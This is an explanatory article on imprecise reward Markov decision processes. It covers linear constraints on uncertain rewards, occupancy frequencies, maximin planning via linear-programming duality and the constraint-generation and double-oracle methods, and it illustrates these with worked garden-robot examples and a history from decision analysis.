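# Imprecise reward Markov decision processes: uncertainty about the true reward as linear constraints

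## A Markov decision process with a set of possible rewards

An imprecise reward Markov decision process (IRMDP) is a mathematical model for planning a sequence of actions when the planner does not know exactly what the user values. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The standard model has one reward function, which measures how good each state, or situation, is. An IRMDP replaces it with a set of candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one. A finite list of linear inequalities usually defines the set, for instance a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each state. The planner looks for a way of acting that performs well across the set, and may ask the user questions to narrow it.

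Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, gave the model the form that most later papers use. Their follow-up, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), mentions that reward functions are hard to obtain in assistive technology and the allocation of computing resources. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) gives the everyday example of a car's navigation device. The device has data on the roads, the traffic and the destination, but no information about the driver's preferences, such as avoiding a certain place or staying near rest areas because there are young children in the car.

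### States, actions and discounted reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set S of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a finite set A of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the decision-maker takes action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A distribution β gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each state and action, or simply r(s) to each state, that measures how good it is to take that action in that state, or to be in that state, once.

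A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, where a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 4 counts as 4 now, 2 at the next step and 1 at the step after that. Discounting keeps the sum finite even if the process never ends. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

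Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such problems are hard because an action both brings in some reward now and moves the decision-maker to a state from which later rewards may be easy or impossible to get.

For example, a garden robot starts in its shed and chooses once between the yard and the lawn, then stays in the chosen area forever. The discount factor is 0.5 and the shed has reward 0. The robot reaches its area at step 1, so its discounted visits there add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1. The value of choosing an area therefore equals that area's reward. If the yard has reward 4, going to the yard has value 4.

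### Counting visits instead of following policies

The sum in the garden example is an occupancy frequency. For any policy, the occupancy frequency f(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits state s and takes action a there:

f(s, a) = Σₜ γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t), with t running from 0 upwards.

These numbers contain everything about a policy that matters for its value. The value is a sum over time steps, and each step contributes γ^t times the expected reward at that step. Regroup the same terms by state and action instead of by time. Every visit to the pair (s, a) earns the same r(s, a), and the discounted visits to the pair total f(s, a), so

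value = Σ r(s, a) · f(s, a) = r·f,

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and r·f is shorthand for it.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy frequency of some policy. The discounted time spent in a state has to come from somewhere: either the process started there or it arrived from another state (or from the same one) a step earlier. For each state s′ this gives one equation,

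Σₐ f(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a),

in which the last sum runs over all pairs (s, a). Adding up the equations over all states is a useful check. Arrivals sum to γ times the total, starts sum to 1, and so the frequencies always total 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the garden (1 for the shed, 1 for the chosen area). Regan and Boutilier's 2010 paper prints the constraint with the discount factor in the wrong place, and the same check on the printed version gives 1 = 0. The equation above is the one Grand-Clément derives.

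The flow constraints and f ≥ 0 are linear, and together they define a polytope, a bounded set with finitely many flat sides. Every policy has its frequencies in this polytope, even a policy that remembers the whole past. Every point f of the polytope also gives a policy that depends only on the current state. In state s, this policy chooses action a with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of f(s, b) over all actions b. (In a state that the policy never reaches, any choice will do.) Remembering the past therefore gives no advantage. The corners of the polytope correspond to the deterministic policies, and a linear function over a polytope attains its maximum at some corner, so a known reward function always has a deterministic optimal policy. It can be found by solving a linear program that maximises r·f over the polytope.

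Suppose the robot goes to the yard with probability x and to the lawn otherwise. By the flow equation for the yard, time in the yard equals 0.5·x plus 0.5 times time in the yard, so time in the yard is x. Likewise, time on the lawn is 1 − x. The value of this policy is 4x + ℓ(1 − x), where ℓ is the reward of the lawn.

For a fixed reward, the value in that formula is linear in f. It is generally not linear in the probabilities that a policy assigns to actions, because those probabilities multiply one another over several steps. Grand-Clément works through a five-state example in which such products appear after two moves. For a fixed policy, the value is also linear in r, which matters more for what follows. A policy's value under the average of two reward functions is the average of its values under each. If f and g are the frequencies of two policies, the first policy has the higher value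 exactly when (f − g)·r is positive, so the boundary between the rewards under which the first policy is better and those under which the second is better is flat.

### Why one reward is hard to write down

An MDP is routine to solve once the reward r is known, but Regan and Boutilier's 2009 paper describes obtaining r as often cognitively complex and time-consuming for users.

An MDP requires numerical rewards. Someone may be quite certain that one outcome is better than another without knowing whether it is twice as good or fifty times as good, and the optimal policy can depend on which. Benavent and Zanuttini give the example of medical decision support, where the designer has to assign a number to the death of a patient, and any finite number implies that curing enough people of a common cold would make up for the death. Regan and Boutilier (2011) point out in *Robust Online Optimization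 of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that the rewards may also have to be specified again for a new user with different preferences.

A reward function is also hard to specify because it has one number for each pair of a state and an action. If a state records twenty yes-or-no facts about the world, there are more than a million states, and nobody will supply a million considered judgements.

Users can also easily confuse immediate reward with long-term value. The yard has reward 4, and the long-term value of staying there is 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, or 8 in total. Suppose the lawn's true reward is 6. Asked how good each area is, a user might give the lawn's immediate reward, 6, but the yard's long-term value, 8. The planner treats both numbers as rewards for a single step, so it sends the robot to the yard, where it gets a reward of 4 instead of the 6 it could have had on the lawn.

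### From one reward to a set

An ordinary MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, P, γ, β, r⟩. An IRMDP replaces the single reward function r with a set R of reward functions, any of which might be the user's, giving the tuple ⟨S, A, P, γ, β, R⟩. Everything else stays the same, including the flow constraints, which do not involve the reward. The user has to specify less in an IRMDP, and a complete reward function is often unnecessary because much weaker information can lead to good decisions. For example, if the user can say only that the lawn is worth between 5 and 10, that settles the robot's choice as firmly as an exact figure would.

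In the linear case, R consists of all r that satisfy Ar ≤ b, where r is a column of unknown rewards, A is a matrix of known coefficients and b is a column of known limits. Each row is one linear inequality, and the rewards that satisfy it fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. R is the overlap of these half-spaces. Benavent and Zanuttini write the inequalities as Cr ≥ d, which is equivalent after a change of signs, and describe the restriction to such sets as very common in the literature. Regan and Boutilier also require the set to be bounded, so that no reward can grow without limit.

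An interval is the simplest thing that fits this form. Say that the lawn's reward lies between 0 and 10 while the rewards of the shed and the yard are settled at 0 and 4. Each statement becomes two inequalities:

| What the user states | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| The shed is worth 0 | r(shed) ≤ 0 | −r(shed) ≤ 0 |
| The yard is worth 4 | r(yard) ≤ 4 | −r(yard) ≤ −4 |
| The lawn is worth 0 to 10 | r(lawn) ≤ 10 | −r(lawn) ≤ 0 |

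Stacked together, the constraints form a matrix A with six rows and three columns, where every row has a single non-zero entry, either 1 or −1. Constraints of this form define an interval set, also called a box or hyperrectangle. Here only the lawn's reward can vary, so the candidate set is a line segment.

Along the segment, the yard always has value 4 and the lawn has value ℓ, its own reward. The robot should go to the yard if ℓ < 4 and to the lawn if ℓ > 4, and the two are equally good if ℓ = 4. The inequalities do not assign probabilities to the values of ℓ, so the fact that the lawn is better on six tenths of the interval does not show that it is more likely to be better. Choosing a policy therefore requires a further criterion. The two main ones are maximin, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case value, and minimax regret, which selects the policy with the smallest maximum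 loss relative to the best policy.

A polytope cannot represent some states of knowledge. It is convex, so any weighted average of two candidate rewards is also a candidate. If a user knows that the lawn is worth either 0 or 10, for example, any linear inequalities that allow both values also allow 5.

### Constraints that tie two rewards together

Intervals bound each reward separately, but much of what people know is comparative. Suppose the yard's reward were as uncertain as the lawn's, with each somewhere in [0, 10]. The possible pairs of rewards would form a square. If the user adds that the lawn is worth at least as much as the yard, the inequality r(yard) − r(lawn) ≤ 0 cuts the square along its diagonal and leaves a triangle.

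The constraint doesn't change the range of either reward. The yard can still be worth anything from 0 to 10 (if the lawn is worth 10), and so can the lawn (if the yard is worth 0). But the constraint gives the robot enough information to choose the lawn, which is at least as good as the yard under every remaining candidate reward function.

Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, study an MDP whose rewards have a known order but unknown sizes, and show that the possible reward functions form a polytope. Gilbert, Spanjaard, Viappiani and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, write the order as r₁ < r₂ < … < rₖ and fix the lowest reward at 0 and the highest at 1. They can choose these two values freely because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same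 amount to each, does not change the optimal policies.

A typical question to the user in their setting is whether r₁ and r₃ together are at least as good as receiving r₂ twice, which the user can answer without giving a number for any reward. With four levels of reward, r₂ and r₃ are the unknowns, and the known order confines them to a triangle. Since r₁ is 0, a yes means r₃ ≥ 2r₂, which removes exactly half of the triangle's area.

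### Rewards built from weighted features

A million states still leave too many unknowns, so the reward is usually modeled as a weighted sum of a few measurable features of each state. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) writes R(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a vector of features known to the agent and θ is a vector of unknown weights. The paper justifies this assumption by arguing that many real reward functions are approximately weighted sums of interpretable features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same form for robots that learn from human input, with features that can be hand-made, learned, or extracted from a language model.

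Constraints that are linear in the reward are also linear in the feature weights. Let Φ be the matrix of features, with one row for each entry of the reward, so that r = Φw for a short list of weights w. The condition Ar ≤ b then becomes AΦw ≤ b, a finite list of linear inequalities on w. The value of a policy is also linear in w. It is the sum, over all features, of each weight times the expected discounted total of that feature under the policy. This form includes the general case, because the weights are the rewards themselves when there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

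How much this reduces the number of unknowns depends on the problem. In some of the test problems in Regan and Boutilier's 2010 paper, six yes-or-no attributes give 64 states, but the reward is a sum of contributions from at most four attributes. Each of these attributes needs two numbers, so there are at most eight unknowns instead of 64.

Constraints on weights nearly always link several weights, because people can judge trade-offs. For example, if a traveller prefers a trip that takes ten minutes longer and costs three dollars less, then 3w₂ ≥ 10w₁, where w₁ is the value of a minute saved and w₂ the value of a dollar saved. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, fit all their weights this way. They start from a cube in which every weight lies between 0 and 1, turn each stated preference into a half-space, and end with a polytope of weight vectors consistent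 with all the user's preferences. The boundary of each half-space passes through the origin, as in the traveller's case, because doubling every weight changes no preference, so comparing trips can't reveal the scale of the weights. Some feature-based work uses nonlinear constraints. *Asking Smarter Questions* requires the weight vector to have length at most 1, which defines a ball rather than a polytope.

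### What the model takes for granted

Only the reward is uncertain. The transition probabilities P are known, like the roads in the navigation example. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, justify this focus on the grounds that rewards are harder to specify than transitions. That is generally reasonable, since one can estimate transitions from observation, although Regan and Boutilier (2011) acknowledge that estimates from data usually leave some uncertainty. Assuming known transitions also greatly simplifies the mathematics. P appears in the coefficients of the flow constraints, so if P were uncertain, the polytope of occupancy frequencies would change from one candidate to the next, and the value would no longer be linear in the unknowns. Grand-Clément finds that computing an optimal policy requires far weaker assumptions when rewards are uncertain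 than when transitions are, and attributes the difference to this linearity.

Benavent and Zanuttini also assume that a true reward function exists, stays the same throughout, and lies in R. This function is the one "in the user's mind", but the user need not be able to state it or even know it. Benavent and Zanuttini rely on a theorem by Weng that preferences which meet certain reasonable conditions always correspond to some numerical reward function. However, the theorem does not guarantee that this function lies in the particular set a designer has written down. If the user cares about something that none of the features measure, the true reward may well be outside that set.

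Finally, the decision-maker does not see any reward while acting. In most of these applications, the reward represents how pleased the user would be, and no sensor measures that. Regan and Boutilier make an exception for simple objectives that can be expressed in observable quantities.

Grand-Clément gives a small example in which observing the rewards raises the value a policy can guarantee. A single state has two actions, one giving a reward of 1 at every step and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random each time earns half of the maximum, which is a value of 1 with a discount factor of 0.5. If the agent could see the rewards, one random try would reveal the better action, and the value would rise to 1.5. This advantage disappears when the set of possible rewards is a polytope. Because a polytope is convex, it also contains the candidate under which both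 actions give a reward of one half. Every policy has value 1 under that candidate, so observing the rewards cannot raise the value a policy guarantees across the whole set.

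## Imprecise preferences as linear inequalities and planning for the worst reward: 1984 to 2003

Decision analysis, the study of how to help people choose between options that differ in several respects, supplied the idea of describing preferences by linear inequalities. A standard method there scores each option on a list of attributes and gives each attribute a weight. Suppose someone compares flats by rent, commute and quietness. A flat with scores v₁, v₂ and v₃ on these attributes, each between 0 and 1, has the overall value

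w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The formula has the same shape as r·f, the value of a policy in an MDP, with the scores in place of the occupancy frequencies and the weights in place of the unknown rewards.

### Turning statements into inequalities

Few people can say that rent has a weight of exactly 0.42. White, Sage and Dozono (1984), in *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty*, therefore ask only that the weights and scores belong to a set. Their sets can express intervals, rankings and many of the phrases people use in ordinary speech. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, survey the methods that followed and list the common kinds of statement about weights, such as rankings, multiples and intervals. Each becomes a linear inequality:

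| What the person states | Inequality | In the form Aw ≤ b |
|---|---|---|
| Rent has between 30% and 50% of the weight | 0.3 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.5 | w₁ ≤ 0.5 and −w₁ ≤ −0.3 |
| Rent matters at least twice as much as the commute | w₁ ≥ 2w₂ | −w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 0 |
| The commute matters more than quiet | w₂ ≥ w₃ | −w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0 |

Strictly, "more than" rules out equal weights. Linear programs can't handle strict inequalities, so the analyst either allows equal weights or requires a margin, such as w₂ − w₃ ≥ 0.05.

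White and colleagues also let people compare whole options. If someone prefers a flat with scores v to a flat with scores v′, then w·(v − v′) ≥ 0. Because the scores are known, this is another linear inequality on the weights. The corresponding inequality for two policies in an MDP is (f − g)·r ≥ 0.

When the scores are uncertain too, the overall value contains products of two unknowns. Intervals on the scores are still easy to handle because weights are never negative, so a flat's value is lowest when every score is at its lower bound, whatever the weights are.

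Some natural preference statements can't be written as a system of linear inequalities. Salo and Hämäläinen mention "the most important attribute is either cost or quality", which can allow a set of weights that isn't convex. With time as a third attribute, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for cost, quality and time both satisfy the statement if ties count. Their average, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), violates it because time is then the most important attribute.

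Statements can also contradict one another. If rent matters more than the commute, the commute more than quiet, and quiet more than rent, each by a margin of 0.05, then adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.15, so no weights satisfy all three. White and colleagues include procedures that identify such inconsistencies. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that automatically removing the smallest number of constraints may discard the statements the person is most confident about. As an alternative, they describe showing the person, before each new statement, which answers would be consistent with the earlier ones. This prevents contradictions but requires more computation during the interview.

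### Options that could still be the best

Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, examines what these inequalities imply about the options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every allowed weight vector. An option is potentially optimal if it is the best under at least one allowed weight vector. Hazen applies the results to a well-known study of where to site a nuclear facility.

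Linear programs can check both properties. The flat with scores v dominates the flat with scores v′ if the minimum of w·(v − v′) over the allowed weights is at least 0. A flat is potentially optimal if some allowed weights make it at least as good as every rival, which can be tested by adding one inequality per rival and checking whether any weights satisfy them all.

It may seem that an option that nothing dominates must be best under some weights, but this is false. Take two attributes and three flats:

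| Flat | Score on rent | Score on quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The middling flat always has value 0.4. It beats the cheap flat when rent has little weight and the quiet flat when rent has a lot, so neither dominates it. However, it is never the best, because one of the two attributes always has a weight of at least 0.5, which gives either the cheap flat or the quiet flat a value of at least 0.5. A coin toss between those two has an expected value of exactly 0.5 under every weight vector, so this lottery dominates the middling flat.

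Hazen shows how dominance relates to potential optimality when value is a weighted sum. Duality connects the two, as the coin toss illustrates. If the allowed weights form a polytope, an option fails to be potentially optimal exactly when some lottery over its rivals beats it under every allowed weight vector.

Such an option may still be worth choosing. The cheap flat and the quiet flat can each turn out to be worth 0, while the middling flat is certain to be worth 0.4, so someone who can't or won't toss a coin might sensibly choose the middling flat. Salo and Hämäläinen similarly consider it rather optimistic to recommend only potentially optimal options, because this excludes options that do reasonably well throughout the set.

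### An unknown parameter in a sequence of decisions

Choosing a flat is a single decision. White and El-Deib (1986), in *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs*, brought imprecise preferences into sequential problems. In their model the reward of each step is affine in an unknown parameter θ, meaning that it is a constant plus a linear term:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + θ·φ(s, a).

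Here r₀ is a known part of the reward, and the known coefficients φ determine how strongly each reward depends on θ. Rewards built from weighted features are the special case in which r₀ is 0 and θ is the list of weights. White and El-Deib assume that θ belongs to a known set and never changes, and that the decision-maker learns nothing more about it once the process has begun.

They look for every strategy that is optimal for some value of θ, which is potential optimality applied to policies. A strategy cannot depend on θ, because θ is unknown. In the garden example, where the lawn's reward ℓ is between 0 and 10, the search would find both going to the yard and going to the lawn.

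The affine form makes such a search possible over many steps. At the last step, the value of each action is an affine function of θ. One step earlier, an action's value is its affine reward plus a discounted average of affine functions, which is again affine. The planner can therefore work backwards with a list of affine functions instead of numbers, and discard any function that is never the highest for an allowed θ. White and El-Deib give a successive-approximations procedure for problems with finitely many steps. For discounted problems that never end, they adapt policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy. They apply these algorithms to a decision with an imprecise utility function and to an MDP with imprecise rewards.

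The list of strategies can be long, and later work on algorithms for nondominated policies focused mainly on this problem. The planner can't determine from the list alone which strategy to use, so White and El-Deib also give conditions under which some strategy that doesn't depend on θ has the highest worst-case value.

### Intervals on rewards and transitions

Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, put intervals on both the rewards and the transition probabilities. A bounded-parameter MDP is the set of all ordinary MDPs whose parameters lie within these intervals, with no probability distribution over them. They also use it to simplify large problems by merging similar states into one, with intervals wide enough to cover the differences between the states.

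A policy then has an interval of values in each state, from its lowest value in any MDP of the set to its highest. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) restate this definition in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*. Suppose a robot heading for the lawn reaches it with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise ends up in the yard. The yard is worth 4 and the lawn between 0 and 10. In the best case, the lawn is worth 10 and the robot reaches it with probability 0.8, for a value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. In the worst case, the lawn is worth 0. The yard is then better than the lawn, so the worst transition probability is also 0.8, and the value is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The interval is [0.8, 8.8].

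Givan and colleagues proved that, for every policy, a single MDP in the set gives the lowest value in all states at once, so different states don't need different transitions to reach their lowest values. Their algorithm, interval value iteration, finds policies that are optimal under either an optimistic or a pessimistic criterion. The pessimistic criterion compares policies by the lower ends of their intervals and uses the upper ends only to break ties. For a fixed discount factor, the number of iterations is polynomial in the size of the problem.

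### The maximin criterion

The pessimistic criterion is a form of maximin. For an IRMDP with known transitions, the maximin policy solves

max over f of min over r in R of r·f,

where f ranges over the valid occupancy frequencies. For each policy, the planner finds the candidate reward under which the policy has its lowest value, and then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. If the true reward is in R, the policy's expected value is at least the maximin value.

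Salo and Hämäläinen list several decision rules besides maximin, including minimax regret and choosing by weights near the centre of the allowed set, and find little guidance in the literature on which to use. In simulations they cite, rules based on central values lost the least value on average, but that result depended on assumptions about the alternatives, such as uncorrelated scores. Maximin needs only the set of allowed preferences, while calculating an average loss also requires a probability distribution over them.

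On an interval set, maximin is no harder than ordinary planning. Let l(s, a) be the lower bound on each reward, and take any policy with occupancy frequency f. For every candidate r,

r·f − l·f = Σ (r(s, a) − l(s, a)) · f(s, a) ≥ 0,

because neither factor in any term is negative: r is at least l, and a policy can't visit a state a negative number of times. So no candidate gives the policy a lower value than l does. In an interval set, l is itself a candidate, since nothing prevents all the rewards from being at their lower bounds together. The worst-case value of every policy is therefore l·f, and the maximin policy is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with reward l.

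In the garden, the lower bounds are 0 for the shed, 4 for the yard and 0 for the lawn. Under maximin, the robot goes to the yard, for a guaranteed value of 4. It would still go there if the lawn's upper bound were 1,000 instead of 10, because the upper bounds do not affect the choice. This is one reason maximin was later criticized as too cautious.

The proof uses only the fact that the list of lower bounds is a candidate, so it also covers some sets with comparative constraints. Suppose the yard and the lawn are each worth between 0 and 10, and the lawn is worth at least as much as the yard. The comparison is enough to choose the lawn, as before. But both rewards can still be 0, so both choices have a worst-case value of 0 and maximin is indifferent between them. To benefit from the comparison, a planner must also check for dominance.

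For feature weights, the reduction depends on the signs of the features. If all features are non-negative, every policy collects a non-negative total of each feature, so the lowest weights are the worst case for every policy. If a feature can be negative, a policy with a negative total of that feature does worst when its weight is at the upper bound. Different policies can then have different worst cases, and no single reward function can replace the whole set.

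### A linear program for any polytope

For a general polytope, the worst reward differs from policy to policy. It always lies at a corner of R, so a planner could in principle find it by checking every corner. But an interval set with 64 uncertain rewards already has 2⁶⁴ corners, about 18 billion billion, and adding comparisons seldom makes the number manageable. Duality, a standard linear programming technique, avoids listing the corners.

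Fix a policy with frequency f. Its worst-case value is the solution of

minimise r·f subject to Ar ≤ b.

Choose a multiplier of at least 0 for each inequality, and call the list of multipliers y. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding them up gives y·(Ar) ≤ b·y for every candidate r. The left side equals (Aᵀy)·r, where Aᵀ is the matrix A with its rows and columns exchanged. If the multipliers satisfy Aᵀy + f = 0, the left side is −r·f, and so

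r·f ≥ −b·y for every r in R.

Each suitable y thus proves a lower bound on the policy's value. The duality theorem guarantees that the best bound of this kind equals the true minimum, provided that R is bounded and not empty. The planner can therefore replace the inner minimisation by a maximisation over y, and merge it with the search for a policy:

maximise −b·y

subject to

- Aᵀy + f = 0 and y ≥ 0
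- the flow constraints on f, and f ≥ 0.

This is a single linear program, with one unknown for each state-action pair and one for each inequality in the description of R. (If rewards depend only on the state, the f in Aᵀy + f = 0 is each state's total frequency, summed over its actions.) Standard solvers find f and y together, and dividing each state-action frequency by its state's total gives the policy's action probabilities.

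Grand-Clément obtains a linear program in the same way and also covers other kinds of set. For a finite list of reward functions r₁, …, r_K, the planner can maximise a number t subject to t ≤ rᵢ·f for every i, without using duality. For a set with curved boundaries defined by finitely many convex constraints, the same approach gives a tractable convex program if duality holds.

### A third area in the garden

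Suppose the garden also has an orchard, whose reward o lies between 0 and 10. The user isn't sure about the lawn or the orchard separately, but knows that together they are worth at least 10:

ℓ + o ≥ 10.

The yard is still worth 4, so going there guarantees 4. Going to the lawn guarantees nothing, since the lawn may be worth 0 and the orchard 10. Going to the orchard guarantees nothing either. Going to the yard therefore remains the best of the policies that go to one area for certain.

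Now let the robot toss a coin between the lawn and the orchard. Its value is 0.5ℓ + 0.5o, which is half of the sum and therefore at least 5. More generally, suppose it goes to the lawn with probability p, to the orchard with probability q, and otherwise to the yard. The worst candidate gives a reward of 10 to whichever of the two areas is less likely and 0 to the other, so the guarantee is

4(1 − p − q) + 10 · min(p, q).

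This is largest at p = q = 0.5, where it equals 5. The reduction to lower bounds no longer works, because the lower bounds for the lawn and the orchard are both 0, and setting both rewards to 0 violates ℓ + o ≥ 10. Planning with the lower bounds would send the robot to the yard and guarantee only 4.

The linear program gives the same answer. Apart from the shed, whose reward is 0, the only inequality with a positive multiplier is −ℓ − o ≤ −10, with y = 0.5. If the user could say that the two areas together are worth at least 11 instead of 10, the guarantee would rise by this multiplier, 0.5, to 5.5.

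### Why the best guarantee may need randomness

The orchard example shows that a maximin policy may need to choose actions at random, which is never necessary when the reward is known. The worst-case value is the minimum of several linear functions of f, one for each candidate reward, so it can peak between the corners of the polytope of frequencies.

The guarantee applies to the expected value before the coin toss. Once the robot is on the lawn, it may stay forever in a place worth nothing. Someone who will get only one outcome might still prefer the yard. Grand-Clément also points out that a randomised policy can be hard to explain in medicine, where part of a patient's treatment would depend on a random number generator.

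Sometimes the planner can hedge without randomizing. If we add a path from the lawn to the orchard, the robot can spend its first step outside the shed on the lawn and all later steps in the orchard. With γ = 0.5, the lawn's discounted visits are 0.5 and the orchard's are 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. These are the same frequencies as before, so this deterministic policy also guarantees 5, and now does so on every run.

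Grand-Clément proves that memory still doesn't help. For every closed and bounded set of rewards, some policy that depends only on the current state achieves the highest worst-case value, because a policy's worst-case value, like its ordinary value, depends only on its state-action frequencies.

If R is also convex, then

max over f of min over r of r·f = min over r of max over f of r·f.

The left side is the maximin value. On the right, the planner learns the reward before choosing, but the reward is the one that gives such a planner the least. The two sides are equal because r·f is linear in each of r and f when the other is fixed, and both sets are convex, closed and bounded. In the garden, the least favourable reward has ℓ = o = 5. Even a planner who knows this reward can get only 5, the same value the coin toss guarantees.

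Solving the ordinary MDP for the least favourable reward may produce a policy that offers no protection. Under ℓ = o = 5, for example, going to the lawn for certain is optimal, but it guarantees only 0 across the whole set.

The equality depends on convexity. If the only possibilities were ℓ = 10 with o = 0 and ℓ = 0 with o = 10, the coin toss would still guarantee 5 and nothing could guarantee more, but a planner who knew which was true would always get 10.

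The maximin policy can also depend on where the process starts, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one policy that is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0, so that only the first reward counts. The rewards in both states depend on the same unknown number t between 0 and 1. In state A, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In state B, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. If the process starts in B, the safe action has the best guaranteed reward, because the risky one may give −1. If the process starts in A or B with equal probability, the risky action is a useful hedge, because its reward is high when the reward in A is low. Choosing it half of the time in state B raises the guaranteed expected reward from 0 to 0.25.

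### Adding policies one at a time

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, solved the same kind of problem on a larger scale. A robot has to cross a building to one of several goals while an opponent watches through sensors that the robot can't detect. The robot knows which sensor placements are possible. Each placement gives a cost function, with extra cost for every place the sensor can see, and the robot minimises its highest expected cost across the placements. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so this is maximin planning over a finite list of reward functions.

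McMahan and colleagues also describe a use without an opponent. Three judges assess a welding robot, one each for speed, power consumption and precision, and any of them can eliminate it from a competition. If each judge's preferences are expressed as a cost function, the same computation finds the policy that maximizes the robot's lowest score.

The problem fits in one linear program, but general solvers are slow on large maps. For any single known cost function, by contrast, finding the best path is very fast. The method of McMahan and colleagues exploits this by building up a list of policies. In terms of rewards, it goes as follows:

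1. Start with some reward function in the convex set of candidates, and an empty list of policies.
2. Find the best policy for the current reward by ordinary planning. If it is already on the list, stop. Otherwise add it.
3. Find the candidate reward under which the best policy on the list has the lowest value, using a small linear program. Return to step 2.

Each policy on the list adds one constraint to the linear program in step 3, so the method is a form of constraint generation. McMahan and colleagues derive it from Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique for splitting up large linear programs.

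The candidate rewards for the lawn and the orchard form a triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). Starting from the average of the corners, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Reward of lawn and orchard | Best policy | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6⅔ and 6⅔ | Lawn (tied with the orchard) | 6⅔ |
| 2 | 0 and 10 | Orchard | 10 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | Lawn or orchard, both already listed | 5 |

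The list never includes the yard. In the last linear program, each listed policy has a multiplier of 0.5, which is its probability in the maximin mixture.

The planner can also stop early with a known margin of error. The best value for any one reward is an upper bound on the maximin value, and the result of step 3 is a lower bound because the listed policies can together guarantee it. After the first round, the bounds are 6⅔ and 0. In the third round, both are 5.

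Step 3 becomes slow when there are many cost functions, and two sensors with 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements, each with its own cost function. McMahan and colleagues therefore developed a double oracle method, which keeps short lists of both cost functions and policies. Each round, it solves the small game between the two lists, then adds the robot's best reply to the opponent's mixture and the opponent's best reply to the robot's. When neither reply is new, neither side can improve, so the small game's solution also solves the full game. This must happen eventually because both sides have finitely many choices.

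McMahan and colleagues compared the double oracle method with solving the linear program directly, on maps of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University:

| Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
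| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

The largest ratios overstate the advantage somewhat, because the computer ran short of memory on the linear program. On the small maps, the new method was still 12 to 30 times as fast. In one solution, the opponent used four of its 32 possible placements about 99% of the time, which helps explain why short lists are enough.

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of rounds the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Unlike in the sensor problem, both players keep acting in these games, and the result assumes that the algorithm breaks ties in the least helpful way. Still, it shows that the good timings of 2003 reflect the structure of the sensor problem and are not guaranteed in general.

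### Why uncertain transitions are harder

Much of this no longer holds when the transitions are uncertain instead of the rewards. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the decision-maker repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, but the decision-maker doesn't know in advance which does which. After each visit the process returns to the start. With γ = 0.5, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and guarantees 1/3. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, see which state follows, and then always take the action that leads to the good state, which guarantees 5/12. Memory helps here because the decision-maker can learn about the transitions from the states it reaches, while it never observes the rewards in an IRMDP.

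Uncertain transitions also make the computations harder. When the transitions are known, a policy's worst reward in a polytope can be found with one linear program, but finding a policy's worst transition probabilities is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and most researchers expect that none exists. The proof Grand-Clément presents uses a network in which only one state has a reward. The worst transitions keep the process away from that state for as long as possible, ideally through a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning. Deciding whether a network has such a tour is a well-known hard problem.

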